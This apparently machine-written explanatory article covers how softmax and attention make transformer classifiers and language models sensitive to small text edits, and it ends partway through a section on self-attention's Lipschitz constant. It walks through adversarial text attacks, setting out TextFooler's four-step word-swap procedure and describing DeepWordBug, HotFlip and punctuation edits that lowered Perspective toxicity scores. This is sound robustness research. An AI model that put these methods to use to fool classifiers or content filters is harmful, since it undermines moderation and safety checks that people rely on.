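# Softmax, Attention and the Sensitivity of Transformer Language Models to Small Changes in Text

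## How transformers read text and what counts as a small change

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and revises those vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets each position draw on information from other positions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Most large language models now use some version of it, as do many smaller models that sort texts into categories.

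Transformers can react strongly to changes that a human reader would barely notice. After training on film reviews, BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, correctly classed "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. When Morris, Lifland and colleagues changed "film" to "films", the prediction became positive (*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, 2020).

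One proposed explanation for this sensitivity is softmax, the function inside attention that turns scores into shares adding up to 1. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, a modest rise in one score can multiply its share. If a synonym or a typo slightly changes the scores, the network may draw on quite different words. Testing this explanation requires knowing what happens to a changed word inside the network and what "small" means for text.

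### From a sentence to a prediction

A tokenizer first cuts a text, such as the shortened review "Skip the film", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. A common word usually has its own token, while a rare or misspelled word breaks into several. Typos and even synonym swaps can therefore change the number of tokens and shift the position of every token that follows. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had to allow for this in *How Perturbations Propagate* when they compared clean and altered texts. Capital letters matter too. In an experiment in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), putting the prompt in capitals lowered the accuracy of a model with an ordinary tokenizer three times as much as that of a model that processes the bytes within each word.

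The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is a row in a learned table. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, each embedding is a vector of 512 numbers. "Film" and "films" have separate rows, and the design does not tie a row to the word's spelling. The network adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because attention by itself does not account for word order.

Inside an attention layer, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match. For the whole sentence at once, the calculation is:

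Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each query and key. Row i of QKᵀ/√d holds the attention scores of token i against every token in the sentence. Softmax turns each row of scores s₁, …, sₙ into attention weights:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Multiplying by V then averages the value vectors using those weights. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that when d is large, the unscaled products push softmax into regions where its gradient is close to zero, which makes training harder. In their base model d is 64, so they divide by 8.

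Editing one word can change the attention weights on the others, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the query of "Skip" has scores of 2 with "Skip", 0 with "the" and 1 with "film". Softmax gives weights of about 67%, 9% and 24%. If we replace "film" with "films" and the new key raises the last score from 1 to 2, the weights become about 47%, 6% and 47%. The weight on "Skip" drops by almost a third, although neither the word nor its score changed.

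The edit affected the output through two paths. In the content path, "films" has a different value vector from "film", and this vector enters the average in proportion to its weight. In the weight path, the new key changed the weights on all three tokens. The softmax explanation concerns the weight path, but both paths act together in any ordinary run of the model.

One such calculation is called an attention head. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices, and combined their outputs. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Each of these two steps, attention and feed-forward, adds its result to its input vector, and layer normalization then shifts and rescales the sum to give its entries a standard mean and spread. Because of the addition, part of the change from "film" to "films" reaches later layers without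 passing through attention.

In BERT, every token can attend to every other token. GPT models, which generate text from left to right, set the attention scores of later positions to minus infinity. Softmax then gives those positions a weight of zero, so a changed word can affect only its own position and the ones after it.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns a vector into logits, one for each label in a classifier or one for each vocabulary token in a language model. A second softmax converts the logits into probabilities. This output softmax runs once per prediction and preserves the order of the logits, so it can change how confident a model looks but not which label gets the highest probability. The attention softmax has a much larger role because it runs in every head of every layer and determines how the network mixes content before computing the logits.

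### Adversarial examples in images and in text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, without changing its meaning, to make a model give a wrong answer. The idea became prominent in image recognition. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can search for the smallest change that alters the label. The original and altered images can look identical to a person. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, write this search as an optimization problem: minimize the distance ‖x′ − x‖ between the altered and original inputs, while making the model assign x′ to the wrong class.

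Text can't be changed in equally fine steps. A writer can replace "film" with "movie" or "films", but no token lies halfway between them. Even the smallest edit moves the input from one row of the embedding table to another, and training alone determines how far apart the rows lie. A synonym or typo that a reader skims past may therefore change the network's input substantially. Morris and colleagues stress that readers can always see that two different strings differ, so the definition used for images doesn't carry over to text.

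The usual substitute is a similarity score. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, call X_adv a valid adversarial example for a sentence X and a model F if

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

where Sim is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1 and ε is the minimum that the attacker accepts. Nearly all the difficulty sits in Sim. Morris and colleagues split it into four constraints, which they illustrate with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Putting "winter's" for "summer's" breaks the constraint on meaning. "Compares" for "compare" breaks the one on grammar. "Am I gonna" for "Shall I" keeps both but would look suspicious in a sonnet, and a line full of stray symbols overlaps too little with the original. An attacker need not respect all four. Someone who plants typos gives up on grammar and relies on readers to correct the spelling as they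 go.

Synonym swaps are the most common way to attack a text classifier under these rules. Character edits insert, delete or exchange letters. DeepWordBug first finds the words that matter most to the prediction and then misspells them. Goyal and colleagues note that a spell-checker can catch many such edits, but they also describe an attack in which extra full stops and spaces lowered the toxicity scores of Google's Perspective service. Other attacks leave the original text alone and append a sentence that shouldn't affect the answer. This is common in question answering and reading comprehension. In any of these attacks, the attacker may have access to the model's parameters and gradients (white-box) or only to its outputs (black-box).

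Newer models are also vulnerable. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) ran older attacks on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Typos from DeepWordBug generally reduced accuracy less than word replacements did. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes attacks in which language models write natural-sounding variants of a text. These variants caused GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B to make errors on classification tasks.

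### The TextFooler procedure

Jin and colleagues published TextFooler in 2019, and it is still a common reference point for word-swap attacks. It is a black-box method that submits sentences to the model and records the returned label and confidence scores. It works in four steps.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's score for the correct label falls. If the deletion alone flips the label, add the rise in the new label's score. Drop function words such as "the" and "when", and rank the rest by this importance score.
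2. For the most important word, collect up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors designed for finding synonyms, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Keep the candidates that have the same part of speech.
3. Put each candidate into the sentence and compare the result with the original, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that maps a sentence to a single vector. Discard candidates below the similarity threshold.
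4. Query the model with the sentences that remain. If any of them flips the label, return the one closest in meaning to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most, and go on to the next word in the ranking.

Step 2 of the attack uses its own word vectors, which are separate from the embeddings of the model under attack, so two words that are close together in one set may be far apart in the other.

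In one film review, the TextFooler attack changed the classifier's label by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". Jin and colleagues tested the attack against BERT on film reviews of about 20 words each. It cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing 16.7% of the words, so it succeeded on about 87% of the reviews that BERT had originally classified correctly. The attack used an average of 166 queries per review.

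### Checking that the meaning survives

Those figures matter only if the altered reviews still say roughly what the originals said. Jin and colleagues had two judges label a mixed set of original and altered film reviews, and the two versions of a review got the same label in 92% of pairs. Morris and colleagues asked more directly whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 stands for "Agree", and TextFooler's output averaged 3.28. In one of its failures, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling", so a classifier that changed its verdict on that review would not be making a mistake.

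They then tightened the filters, requiring a word similarity of at least 0.9 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and added a grammar checker. Judges now agreed, on average, that the meaning survived, but success against BERT on the short film reviews dropped from 86.6% to 10.6%. The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on all five datasets. Strict thresholds reject good substitutes along with bad ones, so the remaining 10.6% is not the share of TextFooler's successes that were genuine. The drop does show how much an attack's success rate depends on the filter, even when the model stays the same.

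The candidate lists contain few true synonyms. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles and examined each word's 30 nearest neighbours in the kind of vector space that the attack uses. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, according to the dictionary database WordNet. About one more was a synonym in some other sense, as "urge" is for "recommend", and 27 had no listed relation to the word. WordNet omits many words that would fit the context, so these counts understate the number of acceptable candidates, and TextFooler's later filters remove part of the list. Still, Chiang and Lee found that similarity filters of this type let many invalid replacements through.

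Automatic similarity scores can miss a change in meaning, because replacing one decisive word with its opposite will hardly lower the score for a long document. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests attacks on language models that review scientific papers, reports that TextFooler changed under 8% of the text and left a similarity score of 0.99.

In the largest test with human readers, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed reviews to 378 people, who gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and to 71.9% of the texts altered by nine word-based attacks. TextFooler did better than most of the other attacks, at 85.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference from the originals. This result is consistent with the lower ratings that Morris and colleagues obtained, because the two surveys measured different things. A swap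 can garble a sentence and still leave no doubt that the reviewer disliked the film. Across all nine attacks, readers still marked 60% of the altered texts as the work of a computer.

However, valid attacks are also possible without flawed filters. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* that people could write many adversarial examples by hand, using word substitutions that preserve the meaning, though these read no more naturally than the best algorithms' examples.

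### Average and worst-case sensitivity

Average sensitivity is how often random edits change a model's output, while worst-case sensitivity is about whether any permitted edit can change it. The two can differ greatly, for example in a classifier for 20-word reviews whose output depends only on the seventh word. Replacing a random word has a 1 in 20 chance of hitting the seventh, so at most 5% of random edits change the label, and average sensitivity is low. But an attacker who tries each position in turn will find the seventh word within 20 attempts. If each review has a permitted substitute for that word that flips the label, the attack always succeeds, and worst-case sensitivity is as high as it can be.

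The theory of Boolean functions gives this a precise form. For a function f of n bits, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, start from the standard definition of sensitivity at an input x, which counts the single bits whose reversal changes the result:

s(f, x) = number of positions i for which f(x with bit i flipped) ≠ f(x)

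The mean of s(f, x) over all inputs is the average sensitivity, and dividing it by n gives the probability that flipping one random bit changes the output. The parity function, which reports whether the number of negative entries is even or odd, has the highest possible average sensitivity, n, because every flip changes its output. A function that copies its seventh bit has an average sensitivity of 1. Even so, an attacker who can choose which bit to flip can always change the output of either function.

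In natural language, some changes to a text should alter the output. Hahn and colleagues therefore measure how much a prediction varies when a language model fills a gap with plausible words. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", plausible replacements for "witty" or its neighbours tend to be other words of praise, and the variance was 0 for the adjective they tested. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", both "honest" and "bleak" can replace "funny", and the variance was 0.58. The prediction should vary in the second sentence because the replacements change its meaning. An average over random replacements thus includes both warranted and unwarranted changes of label, whereas adversarial examples by definition involve only unwarranted ones.

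In real models, chosen edits do far more damage than random ones. Jin and colleagues reran TextFooler on BERT, changing the same share of words but picking their positions at random. Accuracy on the short film reviews fell to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when TextFooler used its importance ranking to choose the positions. Purely random edits would do less harm than the 68.3% suggests, because the attack still searched for the most damaging synonym at each position.

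In a complementary comparison, Chan and colleagues replaced tokens at random positions and varied only how they chose the replacements. They used either random tokens from the vocabulary or tokens selected by HotFlip, a white-box attack that uses gradients to find the most damaging token. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, GPT-2's average prediction loss rose from 3.92 to 4.81 with random tokens and to 5.38 with HotFlip's. HotFlip did more damage in all six models they tested, from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. Neither kind of replacement had to preserve meaning, so the experiment measures the advantage of searching for damaging tokens but doesn't produce adversarial examples in the strict sense.

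### What would implicate attention

A successful attack shows that a network as a whole is vulnerable, but not how much of that vulnerability comes from softmax and attention. The change in the text may have shifted the attention weights, sent different content through weights that hardly moved, or had its effect elsewhere, such as in the embeddings or the feed-forward layers.

Part of the answer is a mathematical bound on how much an attention layer can amplify a change. The bound holds for every input, including inputs no writer would produce, so it can be much larger than the amplification that occurs with real text. Measurements on sentences altered to fool a model are closer to practice. But if attention weights shift when the predicted label changes, the shift may be a by-product of the changed content rather than the cause of the new label.

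Interventions provide stronger evidence. An experimenter can feed the altered sentence to the model while holding the attention weights at their values for the original sentence. If the label still flips, the attack didn't need the change in attention weights; if the original label returns, it did. An experimenter can also replace softmax attention with a different mechanism, retrain the model and generate new attacks against it, since edits tailored to the old model may miss the new one's weak points. TextFooler also defeats recurrent and convolutional classifiers that have no self-attention, so self-attention isn't necessary for this kind of failure.

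## How softmax outputs respond to changed scores

Swapping a word changes attention weights by changing the scores that go into softmax. The same increase in a score can shift a lot of weight or almost none, depending on the weights before the change. The derivative of softmax accurately predicts the effect of very small score changes, but a word swap can change scores by much more, and the prediction can then be badly wrong.

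### The softmax Jacobian

Write s₁, …, sₙ for the scores in one row and p₁, …, pₙ for the weights, so that pᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the exponentials. Raising sᵢ increases both exp(sᵢ) and Z, while raising another score sⱼ increases only Z. The quotient rule then gives

∂pᵢ/∂sᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

∂pᵢ/∂sⱼ = −pᵢpⱼ for j ≠ i

The Jacobian collects these derivatives in one table:

J = diag(p) − ppᵀ

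Here diag(p) has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ has pᵢpⱼ in row i and column j. Each column of J adds up to zero, because whatever weight one token gains, the others lose. Each row also adds up to zero, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels.

In the "Skip the film" example, scores of 2, 0 and 1 gave weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The derivatives of those weights with respect to the score of "film" are −0.16, −0.02 and 0.18. A small rise in that score therefore takes weight mostly from "Skip", because "Skip" has much more weight than "the". If the score rises by a full point, the derivative predicts a weight of 0.43 for "film", but the actual weight is 0.47.

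The spectral norm of J is the largest factor by which J can stretch a small change in the scores into a change in the weights, with both changes measured by Euclidean length. This is the local Lipschitz constant of softmax at those scores. For two tokens with weights p and 1 − p, every entry of J is p(1 − p) or its negative. J stretches a change most when it raises one score and lowers the other equally, so the spectral norm is 2p(1 − p). It equals 0.5 when the weights are even, 0.18 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and about 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. For N tokens with equal weights, J multiplies by 1/N any change that leaves the average score the same, so the spectral norm is 1/N.

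### The limit of one half

When the scores change, the softmax outputs change by at most half as much, however many tokens there are. Nair proved this in *SoftMax Is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2026) for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1 (here p is an exponent, not a weight). These norms include the sum of absolute changes, the Euclidean length and the largest single change.

The proof is short. Adding up the absolute values in column i of J gives

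pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + pᵢ × (sum of the other weights) = 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

which is at most 1/2, with equality when pᵢ = 1/2. The largest column sum is the stretching factor for the sum of absolute changes. The largest row sum is the factor for the largest single change, and it has the same value because J is symmetric. An interpolation inequality then covers all the norms in between. Since the limit holds at every point, it also holds for jumps of any size:

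‖softmax(s) − softmax(s′)‖ ≤ ½ ‖s − s′‖

Many earlier analyses had used a constant of 1, and one had reported 1/4, which is too low.

Attention in real models can get close to the limit. Nair ran GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B on prompts from two benchmarks, HellaSwag and PIQA, and added small random changes to the attention scores. On PIQA, the largest ratio of output change to input change across all the heads, layers and tokens tested was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. Some rows of attention weights are therefore almost exactly where softmax is most responsive, though such rows may not be common.

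A finer bound depends on how the weights are distributed. If p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the largest and second-largest weights, then, as Yudin, Gaponov and colleagues (2025) proved in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, the spectral norm is at least p₍₂₎ and at most

g₁ = p₍₁₎(1 − p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎)

For two tokens, g₁ equals the exact spectral norm, 2p(1 − p). For the weights in "Skip the film", g₁ is 0.39 and the true spectral norm is 0.37. Yudin and colleagues use g₁ to bound the response of a whole attention layer and turn it into a training penalty called JaSMin.

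The formula shows why attention is insensitive to small changes in scores both when one token holds nearly all the weight and when many tokens share it equally. In the first case, p₍₁₎ is close to 1 and p₍₂₎ is close to 0, so the bracket is close to 0. A slight change in score multiplies the other tokens' tiny weights by a factor near 1, so they stay tiny. When N tokens share the weight equally, the bracket is 1 but p₍₁₎ is only 1/N, so sensitivity approaches zero only as N grows. With just two tokens, equal weights are the most sensitive case of all, because each token has half the weight and any weight it loses goes to the other. With more than two tokens, softmax can approach this maximum sensitivity in the Euclidean norm but never reach it, because an exponential is never exactly zero and the remaining tokens always keep some weight. Nair corrects Yudin and colleagues on this point.

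The spectral norm of 1/N can understate how much evenly spread attention changes. Suppose N tokens have equal weights, and half of the scores rise by a small amount δ while the other half fall by δ. Each weight changes by δ/N, so the absolute changes add up to δ whatever the value of N. The spectral norm is still small because it is measured relative to the Euclidean length of the change in scores, which grows with √N. This matters for text because a swapped word's new key changes only one score in every other token's row, but its new query can change all the scores in its own row.

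### Why a small derivative does not stop a word swap

When the first of two tokens scores 4 higher than the second, softmax gives the first about 98% of the weight and the second about 2%. The table shows how these weights change as the gap closes and then reverses.

| First score minus second | Weights | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
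| −2 | 0.12 and 0.88 | 0.21 |
| −4 | 0.02 and 0.98 | 0.035 |

A swap that changes the gap by 8 moves the head from the top row of the table to the bottom row. The two tokens exchange weights, even though the derivative is tiny at both ends. Extrapolating from the starting derivative would give the first token about 84% of the weight, but it actually gets 2%. The word swap skips the steep middle of the table, whereas an image attack that changes pixel values in fine steps would pass through it.

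The global limit of 1/2 does not rule anything out here either. If two scores each move by 4 in opposite directions, the Euclidean length of the change is about 5.7, so the limit allows the weights to move by up to 2.8. But two sets of attention weights can never be more than √2, or about 1.4, apart.

Whether the first token keeps most of the weight depends on the size of its lead relative to the size of the change. Had the gap been 12, the same swap would have reduced it to 4 and left the first token with 98% of the weight. The derivative is also smaller at a gap of 12 than at a gap of 4, so a small derivative often accompanies a lead large enough to survive a swap. But the derivative alone isn't enough to determine whether a particular swap will put the second token ahead. That depends on the trained query and key matrices and on how far apart the two words' vectors are.

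### Competition for a fixed total

Because the weights must add up to 1, adding a token lowers the weight of every other token, even if their scores stay the same. If 100 tokens each have a score of 0, each gets 1% of the weight. If a token with a score of 5 is then added, its exponential is about 148 and the others sum to 100, so it gets 148/248, or about 60%, of the weight. Each original token drops from 1% to about 0.4%. Softmax scales all the original weights down by the same factor, so their proportions to one another don't change. Replacing one of the 100 tokens with the high-scoring one, as a word swap would, gives almost the same result.

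The effect on the output of the head follows directly. If the new token has weight γ and value vector v, and the other tokens' scores and values have not changed, then

new output = (1 − γ) × old output + γ × v

*Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) derives the same formula for video models, where stored frames from earlier in a video compete with the current scene. The output moves by γ times the distance between v and the old output, so a token that captures 60% of the weight changes nothing if its value vector matches the old output.

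Raising and lowering a score also have unequal effects. Removing one of the 100 equal tokens frees only 1% of the weight, so each remaining token's weight grows by about 1% of its previous value. Raising that same token's score by 5 instead cuts the other tokens' weights by more than half. An edit to a token with little weight can therefore strongly affect a head only by raising that token's score. A random replacement may seldom do this, but an attacker can search for one that does, so average and worst-case sensitivity can differ even within a single head.

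Many weak competitors can have the same effect as one strong one. A token whose score exceeds those of n − 1 equal rivals by Δ has a weight of

1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−Δ))

If all the other tokens have equal scores, a token must score 6.8 higher than them to hold 90% of the attention weight in a text of 100 tokens, and 11.4 higher in a text of 10,000. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves more generally that, to keep a fixed share of attention on a chosen group of tokens, their lead has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

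Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this dilution in a trained model in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They gave a 0.6-billion-parameter model a collection of documents and a question, and had it name the document that answered the question. In a layer where the model selects its answer, they divided the length of the relevant document's contribution to the attention output by the length of the whole output. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, this ratio fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The output itself shrank by only about 36%, so the layer still passed on a vector of similar size, but almost all of it came from irrelevant documents.

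Over the same range, the share of questions for which the model's first choice was right fell from 95.8% to 0.2% on the MS MARCO dataset. Softmax does not account for the whole drop. A conventional search model, which compares the question with each document separately, fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, since a bigger collection contains more documents that look right. The language model had also trained on collections of only 256 documents, and its score for the relevant one declined as the collection grew. Still, when Gollapudi and colleagues let only the 256 most promising documents take part in the later layers' attention, accuracy on 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to 18.8%, which is good evidence that competition from the other documents caused most of the gap between the two models. A single added sentence has far fewer tokens than thousands of documents, so its tokens must receive high scores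 to have a comparable effect.

### What the output softmax can and cannot change

The output softmax has the same Jacobian as an attention softmax, but it cannot itself change the predicted label because it preserves the order of the logits. A shift in attention weights can contribute to a change of label because it passes through later layers, which can reorder the logits.

Probabilities are a poor guide to how easily a label will flip. If a classifier's two logits differ by 0.1, the probabilities are about 52% and 48%. Shifting that difference by 0.2 towards the second label reverses the prediction but moves each probability by only 5 percentage points. If the logits differ by 10, an edit that halves the difference still leaves the first label with a probability above 99%.

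The output softmax affects both a language model's apparent confidence and what it writes when it samples, which means drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities. Developers often adjust both by dividing the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 concentrates the probabilities on the leading option and one above 1 evens them out, but neither changes the order. Dividing by T also divides the limit of 1/2 by T, so a low temperature makes the probabilities more responsive to the logits near a tie.

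Attack searches also rely on the output softmax. TextFooler's word ranking, for instance, depends on measurable changes in the model's confidence when each word is deleted. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) removed that signal by rescaling the logits of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, until its confidence averaged about 99.98% when classifying film reviews. The rescaling changed no predictions, so accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 89%, but accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%.

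The classifier had not become more robust. Raina and colleagues fitted a new temperature that brought the confidence back into a normal range, searched for adversarial examples on that version, and then tested them on the overconfident one. Accuracy fell back to 17.8%. The attacker needs the logits and some labelled examples to do this, but not the model's parameters. They also found that some training methods produce this overconfidence unintentionally, and so look like successful defences. Training at a high temperature, by contrast, changes the network's parameters. A model they trained at T = 200 kept 26.8% accuracy under TextFooler even after recalibration, compared with 18.8% for a similar model trained at the usual temperature of 1.

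### Saturated gradients and defensive distillation

A related problem affects white-box attacks, which often look for a damaging change by computing the gradient of a label's probability with respect to the input. By the chain rule, this gradient is the product of the softmax Jacobian and the gradient of the logits. When the model assigns nearly all the probability to one label, softmax is saturated and its Jacobian is close to zero, so the gradient of the probability almost vanishes even if the logits change sharply with the input.

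Defensive distillation, Papernot and colleagues' defence for image classifiers, illustrates how saturation can be mistaken for robustness. A first network trains at a high temperature and labels the training images with its probabilities. A second network then trains on these labels at the same temperature. According to *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), the temperature is set back to 1 on deployment, which makes the second network more confident.

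*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains why existing attacks failed against defensive distillation. During training at T = 100, the network compensates for the division of its logits by T by making them much larger. On handwritten digits, the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. Once the temperature returns to 1, logits of that size saturate the softmax. An earlier attack by Papernot and colleagues, which followed the gradients of the logits instead, succeeded only 0.45% of the time, for a different reason. It weighted all logit changes equally, even those for labels with almost zero probability, and the larger logits made this flaw much worse.

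Carlini and Wagner again divided the logits by 100 before computing the gradient of the softmax output, and made two smaller adjustments. The modified attack then made the defended network output a wrong digit chosen by the attacker in 96.4% of cases, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. The defence had hidden the gradient used to find adversarial examples but had not removed the examples themselves.

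*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) measures the effect. For one loss computed from the softmax output, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, about 500,000 times larger. The paper also compares attacks that minimize the strongest rival label's lead over the target label. Attacks that measured this lead in logits always succeeded, while those that measured it in probabilities succeeded in 44% to 74% of average cases, depending on how they kept pixel values within the permitted range.

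Saturation inside attention can make a gradient-based attack miss a damaging swap in the same way. In a head with weights of 0.98 and 0.02, hardly any gradient flows through the attention weights, so HotFlip can miss a swap that would reverse them. TextFooler runs the model on each candidate sentence, so it would detect the effect of that reversal on the output. A small gradient at the original text is therefore weak evidence that no damaging swap exists.

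### How one flipped token changes the rest of a text

A near-tie in a classifier can affect only the label, but a language model feeds each token it chooses back into its input, where the token gets keys and values in every layer and all later tokens can attend to it. Under greedy decoding, the model always chooses the token with the highest logit, so a tiny shift in the logits can swap two nearly tied tokens and change the rest of the text.

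Computer rounding provides a clean test of this, because the prompt and the model's parameters stay exactly the same. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums, and the order varies with the type and number of processors and with how many prompts the system handles together. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models on 12 such configurations in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one case, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, and the two answers diverged from there.

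With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to the MATH500 problems diverged somewhere across the configurations, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. Divergent wording usually did not change the result. The standard deviation of that model's accuracy across configurations was about 1 percentage point on MATH500. It was 9 points on the AIME 2024 competition, but that set has only 30 problems, so each counts for more than 3 points.

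The margin is the difference between the two highest logits. A token flips to the runner-up only if the runner-up's logit gains more than the margin relative to the leader's. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states this condition exactly and adds that the runner-up must also stay ahead of every other token. A disturbance that raises both logits equally has no effect, however large it is. Among the prompts whose outputs diverged between number formats, the median margin was 0.0.

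Such near-ties are uncommon at any one position but likely to occur somewhere in a long text. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, recorded the margin at 2.6 million positions in text from three models. The median ranged from 4 to 19 across the models, and even a margin of 4 makes the leading token 55 times as likely as the runner-up. About 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1. In BF16, switching to another type of processor typically moved the margin by 0.06, and between 31% and 100% of answers diverged, depending on the model and benchmark. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one flip.

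Cooper and colleagues also traced one changed token to its source. It was the only one of 381,426 generated tokens that still changed after they had removed the rounding differences from most of the calculation. A difference of about 0.00000006 had appeared in the output of the first attention layer on one type of processor. It grew through the network until it decided an almost exact tie between candidate tokens. The final answer to that problem was the same on every processor.

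These rates don't carry over to synonyms and typos, because a changed word can move the logits much further than rounding does. Below a margin of 0.1, the share of positions at risk grows in proportion to the size of the disturbance, but this may not hold for disturbances as large as those from a changed word. Word changes also alter the model's stored keys and values from the start, while *MarginGate* (2026) reports that rounding causes no measurable drift in them before the first flip. Its method rechecks only the steps with small margins, which were 18.56% of steps for Llama-3.1-8B, and this made the output fully repeatable.

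Widening the margins between a model's top logits should make token flips rarer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) tested this in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* by fine-tuning a model to have wider margins. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, token flips fell by 35% and the share of diverging outputs fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. The model also lost 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points of accuracy, with larger losses for larger target margins.

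## How much one self-attention layer can amplify a change

Softmax moves the attention weights by at most half the change in the scores, but the attention layer around it has no such limit. The layer computes each score by multiplying two token vectors, so a small change in one vector can change a score a lot if the other vector is long. The layer then uses the weights to average value vectors, and a small shift of weight between two very different value vectors can change the average a lot.

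### The content path and the weight path

At one position in a text, let p₁, …, pₙ be the attention weights and v₁, …, vₙ the value vectors. The head's output there is p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ. Now replace token j, somewhere else in the text, so that the query at this position stays the same. The value vector vⱼ becomes vⱼ′, the weights become p₁′, …, pₙ′, and the output changes by

pⱼ′(vⱼ′ − vⱼ) + Σₖ (pₖ′ − pₖ)vₖ

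The first term, the content path, is the new weight of token j times the change in its value vector. The second term, the weight path, is the sum over all tokens of the change in each token's weight times its old value vector. The split is exact for changes of any size.

In the "Skip the film" example, replacing "film" with "films" raised the last weight from 24% to 47%. Suppose each value is a single number: −1 for "Skip", 0 for "the", 0.5 for "film" and 0.6 for "films". The output then rises from −0.54 to −0.19. The content path contributes about 0.05 of this and the weight path about 0.31. This split multiplies the change in value by the new weight. Using the old weight would give 0.02 and 0.33, because part of the effect comes from the value and the weight changing together.

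Since the weight changes add up to zero, the weight path depends only on the differences between value vectors. It can move the output by at most the total weight that shifts between tokens times the largest distance between two old value vectors. Here 22% of the weight shifts and the largest distance is 1.5, so the limit is 0.34, just above the actual change of 0.31. The content path contributes at most the distance between vⱼ and vⱼ′.

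For a very small edit, write ds for the change in token j's score, dv for the change in its value vector and o for the old output. The output then changes by

pⱼ dv + pⱼ(vⱼ − o) ds

With one-hot attention, where a single token has all the weight, the second term is zero because either pⱼ is 0 or the output equals vⱼ, which makes the bracket 0. The first term passes dv on in full when pⱼ is 1. A one-hot head therefore copies the content of the token it attends to, including any small change in it, while small changes in the scores have no effect. A large enough word swap can still move nearly all the weight elsewhere, as the previous section showed.

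Editing the token at the position whose output is being computed also changes the query, and therefore every score in that row. The edit can then change the output much more through the attention weights, which makes attention's worst-case sensitivity unlimited.

### Why no limit holds for every input

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. For any number K, however large, there is a pair of inputs whose outputs differ by more than K times the difference between the inputs.

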